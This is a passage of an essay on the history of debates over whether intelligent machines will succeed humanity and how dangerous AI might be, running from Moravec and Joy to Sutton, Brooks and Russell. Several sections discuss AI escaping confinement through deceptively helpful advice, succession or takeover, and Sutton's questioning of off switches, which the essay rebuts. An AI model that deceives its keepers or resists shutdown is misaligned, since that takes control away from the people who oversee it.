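Even if the operation works, it might not save much of what people want to keep. Inside the computer, people could think a thousand times faster and exchange memories and skills. Moravec expected them to replace their own abilities with better ones so often that individuality would gradually disappear, leaving "an incredibly potent community mind". A transferred person who refused these changes would fall behind, as people who kept their biological brains had.

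### Minsky, Vinge and Warwick

In 1970 Marvin Minsky said that people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. By the time he wrote the *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), he had come to reject talk of "us" and "them", and he recommended Moravec's attitude that future machines would be our "mind-children".

Minsky reached this view from the limits of the body rather than from competition. Better medicine had raised the average lifespan, but the maximum had stayed at about 115 years. In the experiments he cited, people retained no more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day would retain about three billion bits after a century, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky expected people to replace worn-out organs and then parts of the brain, until they had turned themselves into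 machines. In the summary under his title, the magazine answered the title's question with "Yes".

This picture is more comforting than Moravec's, partly because Minsky used "mind-children" for two different things. A woman who replaces her brain piece by piece over 50 years may reasonably say she is still herself, but a machine that engineers design from scratch to think a million times faster than she does is not her, and the two could have different goals. People who could not afford the replacements, or did not want them, would still have reason to speak of "us" and "them".

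In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing ideas about the future would stop working at that point. Vinge took evidence for his timetable from Moravec's *Mind Children*, which he cited for the steady improvement of hardware and for an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. His main idea, runaway improvement, came from Good, whom he quoted at length, and he had already written about the subject in *Omni* magazine in 1983. Moravec was also interested in Vinge's work, and his website has a copy of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a version of the same essay.

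Vinge argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it could devise advice that seemed helpful but would also let it escape. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would, he thought, also make it less capable, so less careful competitors would win.

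Vinge's conclusion is too strong, because governments sometimes agree not to use a profitable technology. But he identified a difficulty for any safety measure that reduces performance. Unlike Moravec, he thought the result could be "pretty bad", possibly including human extinction. He hoped people would improve their own minds with computers and become their own successors. Even then, he wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for thousands of years could have with the person it had once been.

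Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, thought machines would take over, and he wanted to prevent it. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), he wrote in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that the reign of humans would soon end. According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997), his robots had the brain power of a wasp, and robots would soon have that of a cat and possibly, within ten years, that of a human. The description also calls for a treaty against the spread of such machines.

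Warwick's ten-year date was badly wrong, and a robot with a wasp's processing power is poor evidence about when anyone will build one that thinks like a person. The book still gave him a large audience. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition, notes the publicity that his views and robots had received in the press and on the BBC. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) complained on behalf of Britain's largest AI society that Warwick was distorting the field's image, and called such forecasters "computologers", who use computer science as astrologers use astronomy. Warwick later decided that people's only hope was to become cyborgs. He reasoned that robots would dominate humans through intelligence, as humans had dominated other species (*Slaves of the machines*, Times Higher Education).

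### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had written much of Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system and co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. He first presented his fears publicly in October 1999 in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. *Wired* published the longer version in April 2000.

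Joy first became alarmed when he read a book that Kurzweil gave him before its publication. It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with his bombs. Kaczynski argued, much as Minsky had in *Life*, that people would come to depend on machines too heavily to switch them off. Joy called him criminally insane but still thought the reasoning had some merit. Joy then read Moravec's *Robot* and found the passage about marsupials "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski.

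Moravec's influence on Joy is documented, since Joy quoted him at length and accepted his hardware forecast. Joy expected personal computers to be a million times more powerful by 2030, enough for the robots that Moravec and Kurzweil imagined. He was less careful in summarising Moravec's conclusion as saying that humans "clearly face extinction", since the passage he had just quoted allowed for taxes that would keep people comfortable. Joy also rejected downloading minds into robots as an escape, because he thought that such a mind would probably not be human in any sense we understand.

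Joy also warned of two dangers missing from Moravec's argument. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might all copy themselves, so a single accident could spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building them might also require only knowledge, not rare materials or large factories, so small groups would be able to cause mass destruction. Joy considered defensive shields and emigration into space, but decided that neither would work in time. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

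Joy's model was the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States had given them up without waiting for other countries, and a treaty followed in 1972. He proposed similar treaties with inspections, and an oath for scientists and engineers based on the one doctors take. He admitted that inspection would be harder because companies, rather than military laboratories, were doing most of the work and would want to protect their secrets.

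The ban on biological weapons only partly supports Joy's case. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years. Biological weapons also had no customers, while each small improvement in robots makes money. Joy's argument about self-copying is much stronger for viruses, which need only a living cell to reproduce, than for robots, which need mines, power stations and chip factories. Inspectors can find those factories, which would also make robots easier to control.

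Relinquishment would also work better against the accidents and terrorism Joy feared than against succession by robots. A government can ban work on a lethal virus without stopping the rest of biology. In Moravec's forecast, robots displace people through thousands of ordinary improvements in cost and performance, and Joy never explained which of these improvements engineers should refuse to make.

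Joy's friend Danny Hillis, who designed supercomputers, told him over dinner that people and robots would merge gradually and that we would get used to it. Hillis may well be right about how people will feel. But people can also get used to bad things, and gradual change gives them fewer clear occasions to object.

### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and others together at Stanford for a public symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to come from studying the brain and copying how it works. Moravec, who spoke after Joy, expected it to come from useful robots whose abilities would develop in roughly the order that animals' abilities had evolved.

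Moravec told the audience that fear of the new technologies was largely a fear of change. He agreed with Joy that people could develop them on a small scale without special materials, but unlike Joy, he concluded that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". He said every small improvement let one company grow at another's expense. He expected society to defend itself as a body does against infection. If someone released an engineered disease, perhaps a thousand times as many people would work on a cure as had created it. As a last resort, he said, people could escape disease by ceasing to be biological.

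Immune systems are a less reassuring example than Moravec intended. They evolved because some organisms survived infections that killed others, and a danger that kills everyone leaves no survivors to adapt. His reply also doesn't address succession. An immune system attacks intruders, but people would choose and buy the robots in his forecast. He spent much of his talk on one such product, a vacuum cleaner that would map the house itself and need about as much computing power as a guppy's brain.

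### Geraci and the form of the apocalypse

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, found the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In those apocalypses, good people suffer in a corrupt world that God will soon destroy and replace with a perfect kingdom, where the saved will live for ever in new, angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil describe people as trapped in bodies that learn slowly and soon die. In their books evolution, rather than God, guarantees that relief will come soon, in the form of a computer world where transferred minds live for ever. They even expect future machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

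Geraci also argued that these ideas affected governments and funders. His evidence includes:

- conferences sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, where many participants accepted such promises and one of the organisers later helped found a group that promotes mind transfer;
- Kurzweil's appearance before Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, which became law in December 2003 and mentions hyperintelligent machines as a concern;
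- a 2007 report by a committee of Congress that cites Kurzweil and discusses the singularity;
- Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found on a NASA site with money from Google, and which had more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places.

This shows that politicians and companies listened, but not how much it changed what they did. Geraci credits lobbying by Kurzweil and others with leading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, though he does not separate Kurzweil's effect from the others'. A law that treats hyperintelligent machines as a concern also seems closer to Joy's view than to Kurzweil's. Most of the evidence is about Kurzweil, and Moravec matters here mainly because he published the ideas first. When Geraci visited Moravec's institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people there said they had never discussed either man's claims.

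Geraci did not offer the likeness as a refutation, and wrote that the predictions shape public debate whether or not they are plausible. A warning of doom that offers salvation can be correct, as when a doctor tells a smoker to give up now or die early. Whether machines will outgrow people depends on costs, growth rates and laws, which a comparison with the Book of Revelation cannot measure. The likeness can help explain why people find the story attractive, and so where they might accept weak evidence, such as for the convenient assumption that mind transfer will become possible at about the time people need it.

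### Sutton and the "cheerful apocalyptics"

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He has used Moravec's phrase "mind children" in his talks on succession. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he argued that no organisation speaks for humanity or can impose a common plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people enhanced by AI.

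Sutton relies on the link between intelligence and power, as Warwick did, and does not need Moravec's claim that machines are cheaper than people. That link is fairly strong between species but much weaker among humans, since the most intelligent people seldom run the country. A very intelligent machine would gain power if it wanted power, or if people kept giving it more to do. Both are plausible, but neither follows from intelligence alone. The lack of a world government doesn't settle whether machines will gain power either, because countries with no common plan have still agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

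Patel accepted all four parts but disagreed about what to do. Sutton had said that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. If kinship is not enough reason to hand power to other humans, it cannot be enough reason to hand it to machines. Patel wanted developers to give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, but parents teach children not to hit people without waiting for the whole world to agree on ethics.

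A 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes people who would not mind if AI pushed humanity aside. One example is Google co-founder Larry Page, who once argued that digital life was the desirable next step in evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Sutton told the *Journal* that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that it would be OK for people to disappear if they were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that few people believe this, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

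The essay accused them of believing that might makes right. The charge fits the remark by Sutton that prompted the essay. He had asked why AIs that became smarter than people should not also become more powerful. The charge is less fair to the view that a mind in silicon is worth as much as one in a brain, but that view does not support replacing people. If the two kinds of mind are equally valuable, killing a person is as bad as destroying a digital mind, and the end of humanity would still be an enormous loss.

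Sutton also asked whether any parent would want a button that could turn off a misbehaving child. Most parents would be horrified, but they have other protections. A child starts out weak, grows up over many years among other people, and remains subject to the law. An AI could become powerful much faster, and its developers can copy it thousands of times. A parent can therefore reject such a button for a child and still want an off switch for AI.

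In a speech in Edmonton in 2025, Sutton compared calls to control AI with attempts to control people, and blamed both on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he preferred "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. It contrasts him with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, fellow Turing Award winners who have warned about the dangers of unregulated AI. Bengio thinks agents programmed to preserve themselves could be catastrophic.

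Cooperation for mutual benefit works only while each side has something the other wants, and Moravec forecasts that people will eventually have nothing machines want. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". That is a good condition, but it gives people the right to refuse. If most people do not want machines to succeed them, the succession can be voluntary only if they have some means of stopping it, which requires the kind of control Sutton opposes.

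## Rodney Brooks's robots and the sceptical case

Moravec, Joy and Sutton disagree about whether intelligent machines should replace people, but all three expect them to arrive. Rodney Brooks has spent more than a decade telling the public that such machines are a very long way off. Brooks was a graduate student at Stanford with Moravec and later ran MIT's AI laboratory. He also co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes, according to his mid-2026 blog post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

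Brooks's scepticism came from his work building robots. He came to think that intelligence depends on sensing and moving in the physical world, which machines do badly.

### How Genghis walked

As a boy in Australia, Brooks read Grey Walter's *The Living Brain* and built his own tortoise, so the early cybernetic robots influenced him directly. Like the tortoise, his six-legged robot of the late 1980s got complicated behaviour from simple parts. It is called Genghis in a thesis he supervised, *Genghis, a six legged autonomous walking robot* (Angle, 1989). Brooks explains how it worked in *A Robot that Walks* (1989).

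Genghis was 35 cm long and weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor that swung it forwards and backwards and another that raised and lowered it. The robot also had two whiskers, six infrared sensors that responded to moving people, and instruments that measured its tilt and the force on its legs.

Brooks controlled all this with 57 very simple programs, each of which stored a few numbers and exchanged short messages with others. He added them in eight steps without changing what he had already built, and the robot worked after every step:

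1. Stand. Two programs for each leg hold its motors in position.
2. Walk on flat ground.
3. Ease off when a leg presses too hard on the ground, so that the body rolls less over obstacles.
4. Lift a leg higher if something resisted its last swing forward.
5. Lift the front legs higher when a whisker touches something.
6. Correct the easing-off when the whole body tips forwards or backwards.
7. Stay still unless something is moving nearby.
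8. Turn towards whatever is moving.

Walking needs little coordination. One program adds up the angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive, and shifts the legs until the sum is zero. Suppose three legs rise and swing forward by 20 degrees each. The sum is now 60, so the three legs still on the ground swing back by 20 degrees each and push the body forward. Each leg's own reflexes swing it forward when it is up and then put it down. A timer only has to trigger the lift in three legs and, 1.2 seconds later, in the other three.

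A newer program can override an older one by tapping into the wire that carries the older program's messages. It can inhibit the wire, which blocks the messages, or suppress it, which replaces them with its own. Either effect lasts two clock ticks (0.08 seconds), so the newer program must keep sending messages to stay in control. In step 7, for example, a program normally inhibits the timer's lift messages, and Genghis stands still. When the infrared sensors detect movement, the program stops inhibiting them for a while, and the older programs make Genghis walk exactly as before.

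The steering program in step 8 shortens the backward stroke of the legs on the side where something is moving. The legs on the other side push further, so the robot turns toward the movement. Genghis could follow a slow-walking person this way, although none of its programs stored the person's position or distinguished a person from any other moving object. Brooks concluded that a robot needs no central store where it combines its sensor readings into a picture of the world. When two programs conflict, the wiring determines which command reaches the motor.

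The layers improved the walking. On a test course with one obstacle 5 cm high, steps 3 to 6 cut the variation in the robot's forward and backward tilt by almost half. But Genghis could do without a model only because its task depended solely on what its sensors were detecting at that moment. If the person it was following went behind a door, it could no longer follow them. It could not have fetched a box from another room, a task that Shakey's planner was built for.

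### Brooks, Dreyfus and the body

Brooks thought the lesson of such robots applied to intelligence in general, and he called for AI researchers to build complete creatures before attempting human reasoning. In 1991 he wrote that such a creature must be situated and embodied, and he repeats both conditions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). A situated robot responds to the world here and now, not to an abstract description. An embodied robot has a body, and its actions immediately affect what it senses. A robot that holds a conversation and changes its facial expression to suit is situated but barely embodied, because it does not physically interact with its surroundings. Brooks's warehouse robots are both situated and embodied, since they steer round people and yield when somebody pushes them.

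The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a related argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A carpenter picking up a hammer relies on her bodily skills and her purpose to focus on the nail and ignore the colour of the wall, without consulting a list of facts about hammers. A programmer who tries to replace this with stored facts must add more facts about which facts are relevant, then more about when those apply, and so on. Dreyfus concluded that a machine that only manipulates symbols, with no body or needs, would not become intelligent in the way people are.

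Brooks and Dreyfus both rejected detailed internal models, but Brooks did not get the idea from philosophy. In a 1991 paper he acknowledged that his work resembled work inspired by Heidegger, though he wrote that it was based purely on engineering. Dreyfus welcomed robots without models but thought Brooks had solved only the easy half of the problem. Genghis always responded to the same few signals in the same way, whereas what matters to a carpenter changes with the job. This criticism is fair, and adding another program to Genghis would not have answered it.

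### What Cog was meant to do

Brooks soon moved from insect-like robots to humanoid ones, which his group began building in 1992, according to his 2026 scorecard. The first was Cog, a torso with a head and arms on a fixed base. Brooks and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein predicted in their proposal that Cog would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience and would go on to more and more abstract tasks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who joined the team, wrote in 1994 that Cog would have an artificial infancy in which it learned from the people around it.

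Cog learned to follow things with its eyes and head and to reach towards objects it saw. It could turn a crank, play with a Slinky, and poke objects to find out where one ended and the next began. The work also led to Kismet, Cynthia Breazeal's robot head that reacted to people's faces and voices. But Cog never progressed to abstract tasks, and MIT retired it to a museum in the early 2000s. Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that it had achieved none of its goals. He reported that Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students and said there had been progress, but more slowly than expected.

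By the standard used here for Minsky and Moravec, Cog was a failed forecast. It produced good research on hand-eye coordination and social robots, but its body never became skilled enough to test whether having a body leads to thought. Brooks acknowledges that in 1998 he gave talks using a slide with much the same pitch that humanoid robot companies make today.

### Moravec's paradox

The difficulty of building a robot like Cog is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". The idea was already circulating in 1983, when Allen Newell called it a "myth" that had grown up in the field, according to the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*.

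Moravec used evolution to explain why sensing and moving are harder to program than abstract thought. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, and those that did it badly died. Abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had far less time to improve it. People find walking easy because their brains handle it very well without their attention. They are bad at algebra, which is why it feels hard and why a computer can outdo them easily. Brooks made a similar argument in 1990, and added that reasoning would be fairly simple once a creature could move about and react.

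How long an ability took to evolve is only a rough guide to how hard it is to engineer. Birds took many millions of years to evolve, while the Wright brothers had a working aeroplane within a few years of starting. But Brooks points out that more than a century later, engineers had only just got a winged machine to land on a branch. The paradox also groups together abilities in which machines have since progressed at different rates. Computers now recognise faces and speech very well, having learned from thousands of examples of each, but nobody has a comparable record of what a person's fingers feel while untying a knot.

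The paradox can make any threat from AI look remote if one assumes that machines must master the physical world before they can threaten anyone, since they are still worse at handling it than toddlers.

### "Relax"

Brooks made this case in November 2014, after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned about AI. In his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub reprinted, he advised readers to relax. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI arising in "the next few hundred years". Other robotics experts agreed. Gill Pratt, a programme manager at DARPA, said smartphones and the people who could get into them were more worrying than killer robots, according to The Robot Report.

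Brooks argued that an AI could succeed in deliberately harming people only if it had a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and hands or tools that could outdo human ones. He judged each of these much harder than landing on a branch, and saw no sign of them in the technology of 2014. A Roomba could find its way around rearranged furniture and circle over a dirty patch until it was clean, but it did not distinguish a person from a chair leg. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

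Brooks was right about the Roomba, but it is safe because it is small and slow, not because it cannot tell a person from a chair leg. A lorry with the same limitation would be extremely dangerous.

Brooks's claim that human-level AI would take centuries also contradicts his evidence. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 forecasts of such AI, in which experts did no better than amateurs and many people put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. If so, the study doesn't justify relaxing any more than panicking, because nobody knew that it would take centuries either.

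### Seven errors of prediction

Brooks (2017) set out his reasons more fully in a long essay, which also appeared in edited form as MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He accused forecasters of seven errors:

1. They overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.
2. They treat future AI as magic with no limits, so that no argument can count against it.
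3. They see a machine do one task and assume it has all the abilities of a person who can do that task.
4. They take words such as "learn" and "understand" in their full human sense when a program has only a sliver of the ability.
5. They assume that exponential growth will continue.
6. They imagine a superintelligence arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged, as in a Hollywood film.
7. They expect people to adopt new technology much faster than they do.

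Brooks illustrated the fifth error with iPods. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, a 2017 model would have had 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped once people could carry all their music. Brooks added that nothing like Moore's law drives AI, and that the success of deep learning was an isolated event.

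Brooks was wrong about AI, though his iPod story is a good warning about trends in general. Companies found that they could keep improving neural networks by training them with more computation and better algorithms. A machine can also be dangerous even if people develop it slowly, so the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on exponential growth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had made that point to an earlier group of sceptics in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014).

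The third error is still common, but Brooks's example has dated. He wrote that a program that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Current models answer such questions easily. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after one month of a first programming class, citing this as evidence that AI was nowhere near improving itself. That was a reasonable description of 2017, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a guide to the next ten years.

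### Russell's reply

The 2017 essay also dismissed the paperclip machine, the standard example of an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal. Brooks argued that any program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replied that such a machine might understand the trouble and still have no reason to avoid it, because avoiding it was not part of its goal. As an example, he wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

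If a program plans lorry drivers' days only to maximise deliveries, its highest-scoring plan will include no rest, because each hour of rest takes time away from deliveries. This is true even if the program correctly predicts that the drivers will be exhausted. Russell made the general point in a 2014 comment. If a system's objective depends on only some of the things it can change, the system will often push the others to extremes, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

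None of this requires malice or consciousness. In the same comment, Russell wrote that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford quoted the comment as a description of its own position. The Lowdown Blog (2019) reproduces a New York Times article in which Russell again set aside the film plot where a humanoid robot wakes up and decides to hate people. His argument about the off switch also does not depend on a machine that fears death.

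A machine does not need hands if it can get people to act for it. Russell's example was social media, where he argued that algorithms designed to win clicks had learned to change what users wanted. Brooks describes what happens when a passenger leaves the door of a driverless Waymo taxi open. The car cannot close it, so the company uses an app to pay somebody about $20 to shut it. Brooks tells this story to show how much human help the cars need, but it also shows how easily a system without hands can hire people to do physical tasks.

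Brooks had better arguments than the one Russell chose. His account of the sixth error implies that people will meet many annoying and mildly dangerous machines before they meet a catastrophic one, and will change both the machines and the world as they go. Safety usually improves this way. The process works if the early failures are small and visible, and if somebody fixes the cause instead of the symptom. Russell's answer to the psychologist Steven Pinker also applies here. A culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so it cannot be a reason for them to stop.

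Brooks also observed that people lived with horses, which are stronger than we are and have their own desires, without proving any theorems about them. But people control horses because people are smarter. Russell preferred the example of chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it.

Today's language models partly support Brooks, because they understand what people want. A model asked to increase paperclip production will readily explain why nobody should turn the Earth into paperclips. Russell argues that understanding is not enough, and the dispute is now about whether training reliably makes a system act on what it understands.

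Russell has the stronger case on timing. He wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. A distant date justifies waiting only if people know that the safety work will take less time than remains, and the same condition applies to McCarthy's 1972 argument for waiting.

### Driverless taxis as a test

Brooks has been unusually willing to let people check his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most of the predictions in the table below take the form "no earlier than".

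| Forecast of 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in a major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | No earlier than 2032 | Running in San Francisco since 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| The "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, 2023 |
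| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | None on sale |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No convincing demonstration by mid-2026 |

Brooks admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the kind he did not expect before 2032. He does not count his prediction as simply wrong, because people still help the cars. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They could treat these as stop signs, but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote workers. The requests piled up, stationary taxis blocked junctions, and the company suspended the service.

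Brooks is right that companies had promised cars that needed no remote help. But his forecast did not mention remote advice, and the remote workers only answer questions or tell the car which way to go; they do not steer it. A taxi with nobody at the wheel is driverless, so his forecast was wrong by eight years.

The cars are also in serious use. At the start of 2026 Brooks put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year. In its own safety analyses, Waymo has found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over comparable distances. But in May 2026 it pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents.

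Brooks often compares his record with that of car and technology executives. He has collected 20 of their forecasts, mostly from 2017, and says all 18 due by the end of 2025 failed. Many were for far more than a taxi service in a few cities. But an executive who promised in 2017 that driverless taxis would arrive in 2020 was wrong by four years, half of Brooks's error.

Brooks's warning about the seventh error, expecting people to adopt technology too fast, has held up better. In 1987, when the Autonomous Land Vehicle was managing 20 km/h, Ernst Dickmanns's van drove itself along a German motorway at 90 km/h. Commercial service took nearly four more decades. Brooks's forecast for 50 cities also looks safe, since Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 during 2027 to prove it wrong.

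However, a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is easy to get right, because it is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or never. Brooks says that he has been slightly too optimistic overall. That is true of his forecasts about robots for homes and old people, but they still count as fully correct under his scoring.

### Hands and humanoids

Brooks's claims about robot bodies have held up best. In March 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use would still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036. He notes that humanoid robots dance and somersault on hard floors they have practised on, but may fail if there is a towel on the floor. When companies demonstrate them handling objects in person, a human operator is usually controlling them. They are also harder to stop safely than factory robots, which have a red button that cuts the power. A two-legged robot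 that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button.

Brooks thinks most companies are training robots on the wrong data. Video shows where a hand goes, but not how hard it presses or how an object pushes back. By mid-2026 he still knew of no laboratory robot that could cope with a cluttered home containing even one step. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses, but other evidence supports his doubts. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus expected home humanoids to be "all demo and very little product". According to Robohub, a November 2026 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, lists embodied AI as an open grand challenge.

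But Brooks's 2036 forecast covers ten more years of research, and he was wrong about how fast machines would learn from data in other fields. The current state of robot hands is good evidence about next year but much weaker evidence about 2036.

### Mathematics and software

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that AI was not about to eliminate coding jobs or replace scientists (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A year later he praised coding assistants for "real progress" but called their use narrow. He still described language models as having learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world.

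The jobs still exist, but AI now does much of the work. Anthropic says its model Claude writes most of the company's code. AI models also do well outside programming. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. In May of that year, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests pick out the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AI models have become much stronger since then.

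These results fit Moravec's paradox, since abstract reasoning came before physical skill, but they do not fit Brooks's further claim that reasoning would be simple once machines could move about and react. The models learned to reason from text, without bodies. Brooks or Dreyfus could answer that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models acquired the results of bodily experience indirectly. That may be true, but it means that a machine can acquire those results without having the experience itself.

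The order in which machines gained these abilities changes what the paradox implies about danger. Brooks expected dangerous machines to need skilful hands, which would give people a long warning, but the planning and programming that Russell worried about came first. Limited manual skill still restricts what such machines could do by themselves. A program can damage a power grid without a body, but it also needs electricity from that grid, and for now only people can repair it.

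## From claims about robot minds to disputes over robot personhood

Brooks judged robots by what they could do. A separate dispute is over whether a robot could have a mind and what people would owe it if it did. Grey Walter raised the subject with his tortoise's dance in front of a mirror, and so did Life magazine when it called Shakey the "first electronic person", but neither explained how to check such a claim. In 1979 John McCarthy proposed a way to check, at least for beliefs.

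### The thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that it is legitimate to ascribe a mental state to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the ascription useful if it helps someone understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat. Suppose it is set to 20°C and turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. McCarthy allowed it three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, at 18°C it believes the room is too cold and signals the furnace. He gave it no beliefs about other things, such as the weather, or about its own beliefs.

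McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and he chose the example partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. Ascribing beliefs was more useful when the upstairs of his house became too hot. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

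He expected the method to help most with machines that people only partly understand. Even a programmer who has a program's complete text usually cannot see what state it is in at a given moment, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. If a shared computer does not run someone's job, an operator can ask whether the system believes the job has just run or the user has no time left. The operator can often test these ideas with little knowledge of the code.

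McCarthy wanted to stop people from ascribing beliefs to anything they liked, so he proposed judging the whole set of beliefs ascribed to a machine. The set should be fairly consistent, include the obvious consequences of those beliefs, and change sensibly with new information. It should also explain the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller one is better. A stone does nothing that needs explaining, so it gets no beliefs. McCarthy also found it hard to ascribe any to a car, although a car is more complex than a thermostat.

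He ascribed mental qualities one at a time and thought an intelligent machine would need beliefs but not love or hate. He also doubted that anyone should build machines that could legitimately have rights, even if doing so became possible.

### Searle's objection

John Searle repeatedly criticised the thermostat example. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and hearing the three beliefs in reply. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) objected that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the sense that people do, then the mind is everywhere. He argued that a science of the mind has to explain what people have and thermostats lack, so a theory that attributes beliefs to both fails. He thought people say that a thermostat "perceives" the temperature because they built it for their own purposes, and that such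 metaphors prove nothing.

Searle's main argument in the paper was a thought experiment, now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass back others. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Since the man is running a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

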